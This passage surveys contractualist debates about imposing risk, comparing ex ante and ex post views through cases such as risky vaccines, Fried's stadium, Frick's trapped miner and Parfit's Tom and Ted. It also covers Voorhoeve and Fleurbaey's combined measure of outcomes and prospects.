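With more people, contractualists don't need that extra weight. In Rüger's example, a vaccine is certain to fail 1,000 children out of a million, but nobody can tell which. Every child's expected welfare is 9.99, against 8 with the safe vaccine. But whichever children the vaccine fails, each of them loses 8, and no other child gains more than 2. A contractualist with full information would therefore choose the safe vaccine in every state. If she accepts the principle of full information, she must choose it now and reject ex ante Pareto. I think this is a stronger argument against Frick than the one about Adam and Bill, because it uses only the ordinary contractualist way of comparing complaints.

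A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 shows how general the conflict is. If we rank policies by the expected value of some measure of social welfare and also accept ex ante Pareto, the measure must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and the weight on a person's utility can't depend on how badly off that person is. The measure therefore can't give priority to the worse off. Fleurbaey later proved a version that replaces the assumption about expected value with a weaker one, close to the principle of full information.

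### What a defender of ex ante Pareto can deny

Utilitarians can deny that the worse off have any special claim, but contractualists cannot do so in the vaccine case without giving up their ban on aggregation. They therefore have to reject the principle of full information or change what it applies to.

Frick resists it. According to Rüger, Frick holds that uncertainty at the time of a choice is morally relevant, and that if a choice was right given the odds, it remains right once the victims are known. The person who made it need not regret or want to reverse it. Rüger compares this to resolute choice in decision theory, where someone adopts a plan and sticks to it even if, considering only the later stage, they would prefer to do something else.

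Rüger is unconvinced, and uses the case Unexploded Mine to explain why. Suppose the villager decides at dawn to stay in bed, and at eight o'clock, before work starts, somebody discovers which labourer will hit the mine. On the ex ante view, his complaint is now 10 and she must get up. She could have known at dawn that this would happen whichever labourer was named. If the delay had made her pneumonia slightly worse, she would have ended up doing what she could have done at dawn, but in worse health. Rüger finds this irrational. He adds that Frick himself rejects resoluteness about forced medical experiments, where Frick will not let a doctor carry out a plan merely because it was once in everyone's interest.

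Frick can partly answer this by saying that the villager's duty changes at eight because her evidence does, and that in the vaccine case nobody has anything left to decide by the time the names are known. But that only means the government has no chance to reverse its choice. It does not explain why the government should ignore a judgment it knows it would make with full information, unless we already accept that justification depends on the odds.

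A defender can also keep the principle but describe the outcomes more fully, as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow. Some philosophers think that equal chances matter only because they rule out favouritism, which is not a concern here because Teresa is known to be impartial. Others think that an unequal outcome is less unfair if the person who did badly had an equal chance of doing well. On this second view, the risky medicine leaves one child severely impaired, but that child had an even chance of full sight. Teresa must then compare this outcome with considerable impairment for both children. If fair chances matter enough, she should give the risky medicine, and she would make the same choice with full information.

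This suits an ex ante contractualist who believes that a child's good odds weaken her complaint when she dies. But it makes ex ante Pareto depend on how much a fair chance is worth. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve insist that having had a chance does not improve the loser's welfare, even if it makes the result fairer. If the loss is bad enough, the fairness of the gamble may not make up for it, so we can't conclude that the policy is justified just because it improved everyone's prospects.

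The remaining defence of the risky medicine appeals to consent. Adam and Bill are children, but adults in their place with the same information as Teresa would ask for it. Rüger calls acting against such wishes "a large bullet to bite" for the ex post view. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that respect for autonomy requires Teresa to give the adults what they ask for. The adults' preference rests on incomplete information, and autonomy plausibly covers only choices that people have a right to make. The medicine belongs to Teresa, so giving the equal one takes no decision away from them.

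That reply is weaker when the decision-maker works for the people affected. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that doctors should not advise a woman to have a test that is a bad bet for her, so their argument does not directly overturn the Task Force's recommendation. But they regard the Task Force's members as public officials too, with a duty of justice towards the women who end up worst off. Suppose the officials could move money from services that bring every woman a modest benefit and spend it on reducing false positives until screening was no longer a bad bet. Each woman's overall prospects might still be slightly worse than with no routine screening, but far fewer women would die early. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the officials could then have reason to pay for the screening, contrary to ex ante Pareto.

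### Adding a complaint about risk

Ex post contractualists who do not want to forbid the risky vaccine can follow Suikkanen, who keeps the ex post standpoint but lets people complain about the risks they faced as well as the harms they suffered. Scanlon allows us to add up one person's objections, but not to combine them with anyone else's. Under the safe vaccine, a child called Ben can complain about his paralysed leg and about having faced almost certain paralysis. Under the risky one, Stephen can complain about his death and about having faced a small risk of it. If complaints about risk weigh enough, Ben's total complaint is larger than Stephen's, and the government may choose the risky vaccine.

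Complaints about risk would have to weigh a great deal for Ben's total to exceed Stephen's. If a complaint about risk is proportional to the expected loss, then on the figures above, facing a risk must count for about three times the expected loss itself. A man shot at point-blank range would then have a complaint about the risk of death roughly three times as strong as his complaint about dying. Suikkanen does not commit to this scale, and says that different versions of his view will weigh risks differently. But he also suggests that a victim of Russian roulette has a much weaker complaint about the risk than about his death. At odds of 1 in 6, this weighting would make the complaint about the risk half as strong.

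## Fried's challenge: can either view avoid counting numbers?

Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, thinks neither the ex ante nor the ex post view gives contractualists what they wanted from their theory. In a 2012 article in the *Journal of Ethics*, published when most of Scanlon's followers still held the ex post view, she asks whether contractualists have any rule for risky conduct that gives different verdicts from adding up everyone's expected gains and losses. She argues that many of their proposals seem to be aggregation under another name, and that most of the others would either stop nearly all activity or apply only to rare cases.

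Fried considers only socially useful conduct that may injure or kill people, such as driving and building. She leaves out crime, because banning it deprives nobody of anything worth protecting, and she treats compensation as a separate question. Her challenge concerns the verdicts contractualists reach. She allows that they might reach the same verdicts as utilitarians for very different reasons, and that this difference could be important.

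### Moral gridlock

On the ex post view, someone who will die under a rule can reject it if the worst outcome under some alternative is less bad. Almost everything people do has some chance of killing somebody, and people do most of these things millions of times, so almost every permissive rule has a victim. John Broome called this result "moral gridlock" in 1978.

In one of Fried's examples, a city wants to build a sports stadium. Each year 100,000 people will attend, and each will get $100 worth of enjoyment, for a total of $10 million. Construction will endanger passers-by. The city can spend more to protect them, but no amount of money will remove the danger completely.

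| Spending on safety | Expected deaths | Cost of each extra life saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 4 | – |
| $10 million | 2 | $4.5 million |
| $50 billion | 1 | about $50 billion |

Ex post contractualists would have to forbid the stadium at every level of spending, because a passer-by who is killed loses far more than any spectator gains. Scanlon thought such bans "too confining" and allowed risky projects if the builders take adequate precautions. On his view, the viewers in his World Cup case may not leave Jones in agony, but they may have new transmission towers built, even though some of the workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's.

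The answer then depends on what "adequate" means. If the city must do whatever would save another life, it must spend $50 billion, and it will never build the stadium. If it may stop earlier, contractualists have to say where. Cost-benefit analysts stop when saving the next life would cost more than the value they place on a life, so anyone who puts that value between $4.5 million and about $50 billion would spend $10 million. Fried finds no other method in the contractualists' work. Scanlon suggested that precautions should not depend on the size of the project's benefit, so that workers building one family's house are as safe as workers building a public bridge. Fried replies that cost-benefit analysts agree with him, because they use the size of the benefit only to decide whether to build, and then choose precautions solely by what they cost and how many lives they save.

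The ex ante view avoids gridlock, but Fried thinks it ends up aggregating anyway. If everyone faces the same odds, each person's expected welfare is the expected total divided by the number of people, so whatever is best for each person also produces the highest total. In the town with aching joints, the compound that is the better bet for each resident also raises the expected total from 900,000 to 999,900. Even if the ache only reduced the value of a healthy life from 10 to 9.99, the compound would still be a good bet for everyone, and about ten people would still die to rid the rest of a trivial discomfort.

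Elizabeth Ashford had already argued, in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* (2003), that contractualism demands too much. Critics often make this complaint about utilitarianism, which seems to require well-off people to keep giving until they are hardly better off than those they help. Ashford argues that, as the world is now, contractualist duties to people in need are not much lighter. In a better world, a plausible utilitarianism would demand far less, but she thinks contractualism would remain exceedingly demanding in any world people could actually bring about. She traces this to the ban on aggregation, using the example of air travel. Utilitarians can allow flights once the passengers' combined gains exceed the expected harm to people on the ground. Ex post contractualists may not combine those gains, so they would have to ground the planes even in a rich and well-run society.

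The usual answer is that banning a risky activity can also cost lives. Suikkanen notes, following Holm and James, that activities such as aviation also save lives. If a town takes its ambulances off the road to protect pedestrians, some patients will die, so there are complaints about death on both sides. Scanlon allows numbers to break such ties, so the ambulances can run. This is a good answer for ambulances and most vaccines, but it doesn't help with the stadium, because nobody will die if there is no football match. Fried also warns contractualists against relying on it too much. Nearly any act could kill somebody in the worst case, so if contractualists ignore probabilities, nearly every choice becomes a tie to be settled by numbers.

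### Mixing the two standpoints

Many contractualists have tried to combine the two views by giving full weight to harms that are certain and discounting the rest. Fried illustrates the appeal of this approach with two cases from Frances Kamm. In the first, Kamm says a town may let its ambulance speed when speeding will save five patients for every pedestrian killed. In the second, the town considers committing itself never to let the driver brake for a pedestrian when braking would kill five patients on board. Kamm says this would be wrong, because when the driver would need to brake, the risk is no longer in the pedestrian's interest.

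Fried accepts that most people react this way, but she thinks the reaction comes from the horror of watching an identified person die when somebody could prevent it. The pedestrian in the second case has the same interests as before and has only learned how the gamble turned out. Contractualists need a reason to ask for her agreement then and not earlier, and Fried thinks they have mostly just assumed that the moment of decision is the right one. Frick's Decomposition Test, published three years later, offers the reason that people have to justify each act when they perform it. But the test draws the line in the same place, so an ex ante contractualist who uses it must still explain why an agreement that was in everyone's interest has no force later.

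Fried also doubts that "certain" and "uncertain" harms are different kinds of harm. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people take it, we can describe the same programme by saying that each person's risk is tiny or that about ten people will die. Lenman would hold governments to a stricter standard than individual drivers, because a small risk to a large population is sure to hurt someone. Fried objects that a driver could then be free to drive at 40 miles an hour on a street where the government ought to set a limit of 25. Almost every activity is certain to kill if near certainty across a population counts as certainty, and almost none is if it doesn't. In the second case, aggregators get nearly all the ethics of risk, while contractualists keep trolley problems and a few rescues. Fried calls what is left "just a luxury concession" to the contractualists' intuitions.

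Lenman's compromise was to have people object after the event but make allowance for what the agent knew. Fried tests it on a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who has run into the road. If the parents must judge him by what he knew, their later standpoint makes no difference to the verdict. But if their grief can make a reasonable act wrong, the driver could not have known how to act rightly. Any view that combines the two standpoints has to avoid both results.

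Fried finds one real alternative to aggregation, which she likes. Contractualists can assess prospects beforehand but give a veto, or at least extra influence, to people who would bear much more than their share of the risk. For example, a company might want to put a toxic waste dump near a poor town, where it would reduce land values least. This may well produce the highest total benefit, but the residents can reasonably object that they get little of it and most of the danger. But Fried doubts that contractualists would allow such a veto against every large construction project, and Scanlon refused one to people under flight paths who gain little from flying. The veto also doesn't apply when everybody faces similar odds, which she thinks is true of most accidental harm.

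Which risks we assess together would also matter. Someone who loses a little from air travel may gain from roads and hospitals, so their prospects may be better under a rule that permits all of them. Fried thinks it is hard to avoid grouping risks in some way like this, but contractualists have not said which activities to include or over how long a period.

### Acceptable and unacceptable aggregation

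James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, accepts most of this description of the problem and takes the ex ante view, but denies that this makes contractualists utilitarians. He argues that some aggregation is unavoidable and entirely proper in public life, and that contractualists can allow it without accepting the kind that makes utilitarianism objectionable.

James distinguishes a rule for making decisions from the principle that permits people to use it. A transport ministry may compare the total costs and benefits of rebuilding different junctions if everyone has reason to accept its deciding that way. James adds that the method must do more than improve everyone's prospects in general. It must also leave nobody with a reasonable complaint about the particular risks the ministry makes them run. Some interests may not be open to trade-offs at all. If only a lottery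 for forced medical experiments could save millions of lives, he thinks the question would be how much a person's control over their own body weighs against those lives, whatever the odds of being chosen.

James contrasts this view with an argument by John Harsanyi, who held that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose rules that maximize average welfare, which in a population of fixed size also maximizes total welfare. Ex ante contractualists do not ask anybody to imagine being someone else. Suppose a policy gives 999 people a gain of 0.02 each and one person a loss of 9. Harsanyi's chooser would accept it, expecting to gain about 0.011. If everyone knows who will lose, an ex ante contractualist compares a complaint of 9 with complaints of 0.02 and rejects the policy. If each of the thousand people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the loser, both accept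 it, because everyone's expected gain is about 0.011.

James is therefore right that the two theories differ, and the difference matters a great deal to people who live beside a waste dump. But it disappears when everybody runs the same risk, which Fried considers the typical case. James can say that aggregation is acceptable in that case because each person has reason to agree to it. He can also explain why an authority that sets speed limits has to consider risks that a driver can ignore, though not how fast anyone may drive. The chance of killing someone on one trip to the shops may be too small for the driver to take into account, but the same chance repeated over thousands of trips can matter to the authority.

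On the missing formula, James replies that cost-benefit analysts also rely on moral judgment. Someone must decide that their method is right for a given choice, and he thinks its definite answers have no more authority than a coin toss until someone justifies the method morally. That is a fair reply, but contractualists still have to say how much the city should spend on its stadium.

### Counting both the harm and the risk

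Suikkanen proposes counting complaints about risk alongside complaints about harm. His proposal deserves a separate test because he published it after Fried's article and designed it to keep what is attractive in both views. He assesses the risk by how often the principle as a whole causes the harm to members of the population.

If a complaint about risk equals the person's expected loss multiplied by some weight, the risky vaccine is permissible only with a weight of about 3. The compound in the water requires a larger weight because it benefits each person less.

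| Risky policy | Benefit to each person | Loss to each person who dies | Weight needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine that may fail, instead of certain paralysis in one leg | 2 | 8 | about 3 |
| Compound in the water, if the ache costs 1 | 1 | 9 | about 8 |
| Compound in the water, if the ache costs 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.9 | about 99 |

With a weight of 5, the government may use the risky vaccine, but the council may not treat the water for either ache. This is a middle position. It permits some risks without aggregating, because the number of people who have the ache makes no difference, but it still forbids a lot. The pleasure of a football match or the convenience of a car is very small beside a life, so the weight would have to be in the hundreds or more to permit stadiums and ordinary driving. A death would then add almost nothing to the complaint of a man who had lived under a serious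 risk of it. That is close to Fried's first objection to Lenman, that the later standpoint makes no difference. Suikkanen avoids her second objection, about blaming careful people for bad luck, as long as he counts only harms that were foreseeable when the agent acted.

Suikkanen might reply that complaints about risk need not grow in proportion to expected loss. He says that some version of his view will match the right verdicts in these cases, whatever they turn out to be. He considers this a strength because it stops ex ante contractualists from objecting to his view by citing particular verdicts. But it also means we have to know the verdicts before we can choose the version. Fried asked what justifies one trade-off between safety and other goods over another, and choosing the weight of complaints to fit the verdicts doesn't answer that question.

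### One trapped miner and a hundred others

Both views have trouble with numbers in Frick's Miners case. Gareth, a miner, is trapped in a collapsed shaft and is virtually certain to die unless his employers pay for an expensive rescue. They could instead spend the money to make the mine safer, which would cut each of the other 100 miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent and save two lives in expectation.

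On the ex ante view, Gareth has a complaint about an almost certain death, and each of the others has a complaint about an extra 2 per cent risk of death. His complaint is about fifty times as strong as any of theirs, and they may not combine theirs, so the employers should rescue him. Frick agrees, but thinks ex post contractualists cannot reach this verdict. He thinks they would treat the complaints of those who die on either side as equally strong, break the tie by counting deaths, and leave Gareth in the shaft to prevent two deaths rather than one.

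Rüger replies that two expected deaths differ from two certain deaths. If the miners' risks are independent, the chance that exactly two will die from the avoidable risk is about 27 per cent, and the chance that at least two will is about 60 per cent. He says an ex post contractualist should take these probabilities into account and may still favour rescuing Gareth.

Whether she does depends on how she uses them. If she asks what she would do with full information, she would spend the money on safety if at least two miners would otherwise die (a 60 per cent chance) and rescue Gareth if nobody would (13 per cent). The options tie if exactly one would die (27 per cent), so this method leans towards safety. If she instead multiplies the strongest complaint by the chance that somebody will have it, the complaint against the rescue is 0.87 of a death and the complaint against leaving Gareth is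 close to 1, so she rescues him. This second result is fragile, because with 200 other miners the 0.87 would be 0.98.

The ex ante verdict stays the same even when the number of expected deaths should change it. If 1,000 other miners work there, rescuing Gareth will lead to about twenty deaths, and the chance that it will lead to none is roughly 1 in 600 million. Each miner's extra risk is still only 2 per cent, so the ex ante view still favours rescuing Gareth, as it would with a million miners and 20,000 expected deaths. Frick admits that his theory "goes too far" in such cases. He thinks that at some number of deaths, which may be more or fewer than twenty, the employers should spend the money on safety instead. To explain why, he limits what contractualism can settle and adds a principle about people's well-being in general, on which a much greater loss of life counts against the rescue.

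Rüger answers that ex post contractualists can use the same principle. They can say that the safe vaccine minimises the strongest complaint but leaves a million children with a paralysed leg, and that such a large total loss outweighs the deaths. On his figures, the children lose 2,000,000 units of welfare in total with the safe vaccine, compared with full health, and about 10,000 with the risky one. Suikkanen agrees that if Frick may appeal to such principles, his opponents may too. Rüger doesn't recommend the move to either side. He thinks that if contractualists can call on another principle whenever they dislike a verdict, their theory predicts very little and we can hardly test it.

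Rüger is right that the extra principle must be available to both views, but ex post contractualists would need it more often. Frick needs it when some people's prospects can improve only if others' get worse, and one group is much larger than the other. An ex post contractualist who wants to permit the risky vaccine, the treated water and most driving needs it for ordinary policies that benefit everyone in expectation. Most questions about risk would then depend on the extra principle, much as Fried predicted.

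Suikkanen tries to get both verdicts in the mine case without appealing to anything outside contractualism. Gareth can complain about his death and also about being abandoned, because people assure one another of help in an emergency. The second complaint breaks the tie in his favour against two accidental deaths. When the rescue would lead to 20,000 deaths, the miners who die can complain about their deaths and about facing a serious risk throughout their lives, and together these complaints outweigh Gareth's.

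But each miner's extra risk is 2 per cent in both cases. Suikkanen gets a larger risk in the second case by asking how dangerous it would be for everyone to live under a general principle that requires rescues at any cost. In a country of 60 million people, 20,000 deaths come to a risk of 1 in 3,000 for each person, while two deaths come to 1 in 30 million. Each figure is the number of deaths divided by the population, so although the complaint belongs to one person, ranking principles by its strength is the same as ranking them by how many people they kill. The employers may also have assured all their miners of a reasonably safe mine, in which case they have let down others besides Gareth.

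### When a policy is the best bet for everyone

Fried returned to the subject in 2020 in *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, after several contractualists had moved to the ex ante view. She accepted that this move solved one problem, because the wrongness of an act no longer depended on its consequences. But she concluded that the ex ante view applies only to a few stylised cases, which philosophers often discuss and which rarely arise elsewhere. A policy that improves everyone's prospects may be one of these, and her dilemma affects the two views very differently in such a case.

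Where the ex ante Pareto principle applies, it never conflicts with utilitarianism, because the policy that is best for each person also has the highest expected total well-being. This confirms what Fried says about the verdicts, but it's a weak objection to the ex ante view. Like Clara, each resident who drinks the treated water has reason to accept the risk for her own sake, and nobody has to add her gains to anyone else's. She and a utilitarian agree about the policy for different reasons, and Fried allows for this possibility.

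Ex ante contractualism and cost-benefit analysis can also disagree after the collapse. Suppose the miners choose a rule beforehand, when any one of the 101 might be the man who is trapped. Each has about a 2 per cent chance of dying if the rule is to spend the money on safety, and about a 3 per cent chance if it is to rescue the trapped man. The safety rule is better for everyone, and a utilitarian would keep to it. An ex ante contractualist who accepts Frick's Decomposition Test would still have to rescue Gareth once he is in the shaft. This is a real difference between the views, but it leaves the miners, like the pilots, with worse odds beforehand.

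Gridlock is a much more serious problem for ex post contractualists, because a policy can give everyone the best prospects and still kill people who would otherwise have lived. They can permit such a policy if the alternatives would also kill people, or if the population is so small that there will probably be no victim. They can't permit it merely because many people benefit. When the population is large and each person's benefit is modest, they must either accept that the policy is forbidden or let another principle override the victim's complaint.

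A policy can also be better for everyone than doing nothing without being the best available policy for everyone. Suppose every resident of Fried's city would gain from the stadium, including those who have to walk past the building site. Some residents walk past it every day and others hardly ever do, but all pay for the protective screens through their taxes. Two lives depend on whether the city spends $1 million or $10 million on safety. Spending the larger amount would be better for some residents and worse for others, so the ex ante Pareto principle doesn't settle which amount the city should choose.

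## What the separateness of persons requires when outcomes are uncertain

People who respect the separateness of persons accept trades within one life but not between lives. The distinction is easy to apply when everyone knows what an act will do, because we can see who gains and who loses. It is harder to apply to a risky policy, which can look like a trade within each person's life before anyone knows the result and like a trade between lives afterwards.

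Ex ante contractualists evaluate a policy by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. With Frick's risky vaccine, nobody asks a child to give up anything for another child, because the gamble is in each child's own interest. On this interpretation, a government respects the separateness of persons if it weighs each person's possible loss only against that person's possible gain.

Ex post contractualists assess the same policy by its results. Each child who died lost the life on crutches she would otherwise have had. She gained nothing in return, because she never received the full health she had an excellent chance of. Only other children gained, and their healthy legs do not benefit her, just as the viewers' enjoyment of the football does not benefit Jones.

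An ex ante contractualist can argue that the deaths of some children did not make the others healthy, since each child's outcome was independent of the others'. An ex post contractualist can reply that the government chose between two vaccines knowing that, with one of them, some children would die and the rest would be spared a disability. Both descriptions are accurate, so to choose between the two views we need to know when a possible gain to someone can justify a loss to that same person.

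### One patient and a hundred

The best-known attempt to answer this comes from a dispute about a different theory, prioritarianism, which Parfit called the Priority View. It holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) objected that prioritarians cannot distinguish a risk to one person from a conflict between several people.

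Suppose a patient will soon develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal chances. A doctor must treat her before anyone can tell which it will be. One treatment would ease the severe impairment, the other would cure the slight one, and neither would help with both. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority* (2018), gave figures for a similar choice about where to bring up a child, and these also suit the medical case.

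| | Welfare if the impairment is severe | Welfare if it is slight | Expected welfare of the one patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ease the severe impairment | 39 | 60 | 49.5 |
| Cure the slight impairment | 30 | 70 | 50 |

The treatment that cures the slight impairment is better for the patient in expectation, so the doctor may choose it. If the patient turns out to have the severe impairment, the doctor can still tell her, "I did the best I could for you with the information I had."

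Now suppose there are a hundred patients, the doctor knows which fifty have each impairment, and she can supply only one of the treatments. She can give fifty people at level 60 a gain of 10 each, or fifty people at level 30 a gain of 9 each. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think she should help the severely impaired, although the total gain is smaller. She could not tell a severely impaired patient that the other treatment had been a good bet for him, because it had no chance of helping him.

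Utilitarians would cure the slight impairment in both cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that prioritarians make the opposite mistake and would ease the severe impairment in both. If we give priority to the worse off by adding up the square roots of people's welfare, easing the severe impairment scores 13.99 for each pair of patients and curing the slight one scores 13.84. For the single patient we halve both figures, so their order stays the same. The prioritarian doctor would therefore give her the treatment that is worse for her in expectation, even though nobody else is involved.

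As in the case of Adam and Bill, contractualists get the right result for the hundred patients only if being badly off strengthens a person's complaint. Otherwise the slightly impaired patients would have the stronger complaint, because each stands to lose 10 and a severely impaired patient stands to lose only 9.

Contractualists disagree about the case in which the doctor knows that fifty patients will have the slight impairment and fifty the severe one, but not which patients will have which. Each patient has an even chance of either impairment, as the single patient did, but some will certainly end up much worse off than others. In their 2011 response to the philosopher Roger Crisp, *Reply to Crisp*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve accepted that when everybody has such a chance, the doctor can justify to each patient a cure for the slight impairment, as the best bet for that patient. She can't give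 this justification to patients she already knows will have the severe impairment.

Otsuka later decided that he and Voorhoeve had run two objections together. In *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (2012), he argued that prioritarians overlook both the justification we can give someone by pointing to her own prospects and the way different people's claims compete. He credits Gabriel Wollner's doctoral thesis with showing that these two considerations conflict when one person's bad luck is another's good luck. The gamble is then in everybody's interest beforehand, but it still leaves a badly off person without help, even though his claim to it was stronger than that of the person who benefited.

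In such cases Otsuka sides with the person who ends up worse off. He thinks we may rely on expected welfare when we have no better guide, but not when we can work out what we would do with full information. His view is therefore close to the ex ante view when there is one patient and to the ex post view when there are many.

### Tom's complaint

Parfit thought this position unstable. In *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), he imagines a stranger, Tom, who is equally likely to be very badly off, at level 10, or very well off, at level 80. We cannot ask Tom what he would prefer. One act would raise him to 20 if he is badly off, and another would raise him to 91 if he is well off. His expected welfare is 50 with the first act and 50.5 with the second. Another version of the case adds Ted, who is well off if Tom is badly off, and vice versa.

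Considering only the people our act could affect, Otsuka would choose the second act when Tom is alone and the first when Ted is there too. Parfit objects that Ted's presence changes nothing for Tom, who has the same chances and possible gains in both versions. If we choose the second act and Tom turns out to be badly off, he can complain that we should have helped him. Otsuka agrees that when Ted is there, we cannot answer Tom by pointing out that his prospects were better. Parfit asks why that answer should satisfy Tom when he is alone.

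One reply is that the first act is certain to help somebody who is badly off when there are two people, but has only an even chance of doing so when there is only Tom. Parfit does not think this can matter. If we ought to choose an act that will save ten lives over one that will save five, we ought to make the same choice when each act has only an even chance of working.

Parfit concludes that we should choose the first act in both versions, even though it gives both men worse prospects in the version with Ted. It would be very odd to choose an act that was actually worse for everybody, but this act is worse for both men only in expectation, and we know that it will be better for whichever man is badly off. He adds that if we look only at people's prospects, we ignore any special reason to help the worse off, much as Harsanyi does in his argument for average welfare.

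Ex ante contractualists can agree with Parfit that the two versions are alike and draw the opposite conclusion. If Tom has no good complaint when he is alone, as Frick says of Clara, then he does not gain one when Ted is present. Parfit's argument for treating the two versions alike is strong, but it gives no reason to start from our verdict on one version rather than the other.

Parfit starts where he does out of caution. He describes a patient called Dick, who is unconscious when his doctors have to choose between treatments, one of which is a gamble. Dick could reasonably take the gamble for himself, but many people think it would be wrong for the doctors to take it for him. Others, including Porter (2012) in *In Defence of the Priority View*, have also defended prioritarians in this way. Parfit accepts that if Dick is awake and prefers the gamble, the doctors may have to respect his wishes.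 That is a large concession, because a government can often ask people what they want or make a good guess.

Parfit was answering an article in the same issue of *Utilitas*, so Otsuka's response came later. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey report in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?* (2016) that Otsuka defended his position at length in 2015, arguing that when only one person's interests are at stake, whatever is better for that person's sake is morally better. They add that we should usually give someone $100,000 rather than an even chance of $200,000 or nothing, because the second $100,000 would do him less good than the first. But their welfare figures, like those for Adam and Bill, already allow for this sensible caution, so a doctor who adds further caution is more cautious than an ideally rational patient would be on his own behalf. Otsuka's argument does not depend on measuring welfare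 in this way.

This is a good answer about Tom alone, but Otsuka still has to explain why Ted makes a difference. His best explanation is that Tom's and Ted's claims compete. When Tom is alone and the gamble fails, nobody gets anything, and we had only Tom's own chance of benefiting to weigh against his loss. When Ted is there, Tom can also complain that we let the benefit go to a man who was already far better off. Parfit says that Tom's complaint could be exactly the same in both versions. That is true of his complaint about ending up at 10, but he can complain about Ted's benefit only if Ted exists. Ex ante contractualists will reply that we chose the gamble because it was the better bet for each man, not to favour Ted.

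### Counting prospects as well as outcomes

Parfit came to give some weight to prospects. In one case, Jack is 40 and ill. One treatment would let him live to 70, and another would give him equal chances of living to 60 or to 90. In another case, Jack and Jill are both 40 and ill and must have the same kind of treatment. The safe treatment would let both live to 70. With the risky one, it is equally likely that Jack lives to 60 and Jill to 70, or that Jack lives to 70 and Jill to 90.

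In the first case, the gamble raises Jack's life expectancy from 70 to 75. In the second, it lowers his to 65 and raises Jill's to 80. Otsuka and Voorhoeve said prioritarians could not treat these cases differently. Parfit replies that they can if they give priority to people whose prospects are worse as well as to people who fare worse. On this view, there is less reason to take the gamble in the second case, where Jack bears the risk and Jill gets the chance of a longer life.

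Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey also count both final and expected welfare. To decide what is fair, they measure how much a person has received in a given outcome. This measure, m, is the person's final welfare, w (how well their life actually goes), plus an amount that depends on their expected welfare, e, at the time of the decision, so m = w + f(e). The function f always rises with e, but more and more slowly, so an improvement in poor prospects adds more than an equal improvement in good ones.

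Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey use two examples to argue that both outcomes and prospects matter. Suppose we can either give Edie and Fred a welfare of 60 each or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 80 and which gets 40. Each has an expected welfare of 60 either way, but Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think we should clearly give them 60 each, so outcomes must count. Now suppose we can either toss a coin to decide which of Gina and Herb gets 80 and which gets 40, or simply give Gina 79 and Herb 41. The second plan improves the worst outcome by one unit, but Herb loses his chance of 80. They would toss the coin, so prospects must count too. As the guaranteed amounts become more equal, we should at some point stop preferring the coin. They think this point comes fairly early, because outcomes matter more than prospects.

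To judge a policy, they take each possible outcome and ask what level of well-being would be just as good if everyone had it. An outcome with one person at 40 and another at 80 might be as good as one with both at 50. They then average these levels, weighted by probability. When one person is considered in isolation, there is no inequality, so they favor the option with the higher expected well-being, as Otsuka and Voorhoeve said they should.

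A contractualist who borrows the measure can apply it to the vaccines. Suppose, for simplicity, that each unit of expected welfare adds a fixed amount, k. A child who dies under the risky vaccine has 0 + 9.99k and would have had 8 + 8k under the safe one, so her complaint is 8 − 1.99k. A child left on crutches under the safe vaccine has a complaint of 2 + 1.99k, because the risky one would very probably have given her full health. The two complaints are equal when k is about 1.5. Anyone who thinks outcomes matter more than prospects will set k below 1, and so must choose the safe vaccine. For the compound that cures a whole town's aching joints, k would have to be about 4 for the complaints to be equal.

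Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey could reach a different verdict because they do not share the contractualist ban on aggregation. Suppose we find the equal level by averaging the square roots of the children's final welfare and squaring the result. The deaths of 1,000 children in a million then lower it only to 9.98. That is well above 8, so they would choose the risky vaccine unless they were much more concerned about the worst off than this formula implies. The combined measure specifies what to compare, but we still have to decide whether many people's gains can outweigh one person's death.

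Their method also lets people with nothing at stake affect the verdict. Suppose Dave will be at 60 whatever we do. A slightly favourable gamble may be right for Chelsey if we consider her alone but wrong if we also consider Dave, because it is sure to leave one of them better off than the other. This is true even if Dave died long ago. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey accept this because they think unfairness consists in how one life compares with another. Contractualists cannot easily agree, because Dave has no complaint against either option.

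*Egalitarianism about expected utility*, a reply in *Ethics*, raised two further problems for Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's measure. Extending it to choices that affect how many people will exist brings in the difficulties of judging populations by average welfare. The measure also does not always fit the ideas they used to support it.

### Does a possible gain compensate the loser?

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey assume that a chance of a benefit does nothing for a person's final welfare if the benefit never comes. They add that the chance was still worth seeking for her sake. On this account, a possible gain can explain why a gamble was reasonable, but it doesn't compensate the person who loses.

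If an equal chance of gaining 20 fully compensated whichever child lost 20 and ended up with 40, the coin toss would be just as good as giving Edie and Fred 60 each. An ex ante contractualist can call this choice a tie without believing that anyone is compensated, because he can say that neither child has a complaint beforehand. But if he does believe that the chance compensates for the loss, he must say that a child who ends up with 40 has no uncompensated loss, which is very hard to accept.

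Another of Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's examples shows more precisely how a possible gain matters. A couple will have one child, who is equally likely to be a girl, Ann, or a boy, Bob. We can help them move to a place where the child will have a welfare of 60, or to one where Ann would have 40 and Bob would have 80. They think we clearly should choose the first place. Io, by contrast, already exists, and we can give her either a sure 60 or an even chance of 40 or 80. They think that, if we consider only her, we may choose either.

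The possible levels of welfare are the same in both cases, and in neither does the person who ends up at 40 live alongside someone who has 80. But Io had a chance of 80 herself, whereas in the couple's case only Bob could have had it. We can tell Io that the gamble was as good for her as the sure thing, but we cannot tell Ann this, because her life in that place was going to be worth 40 if she was born at all. Yet Ann's life at 40 is no worse than Io's, so Io's chance has not compensated her, but only given us something to say in defence of our choice.

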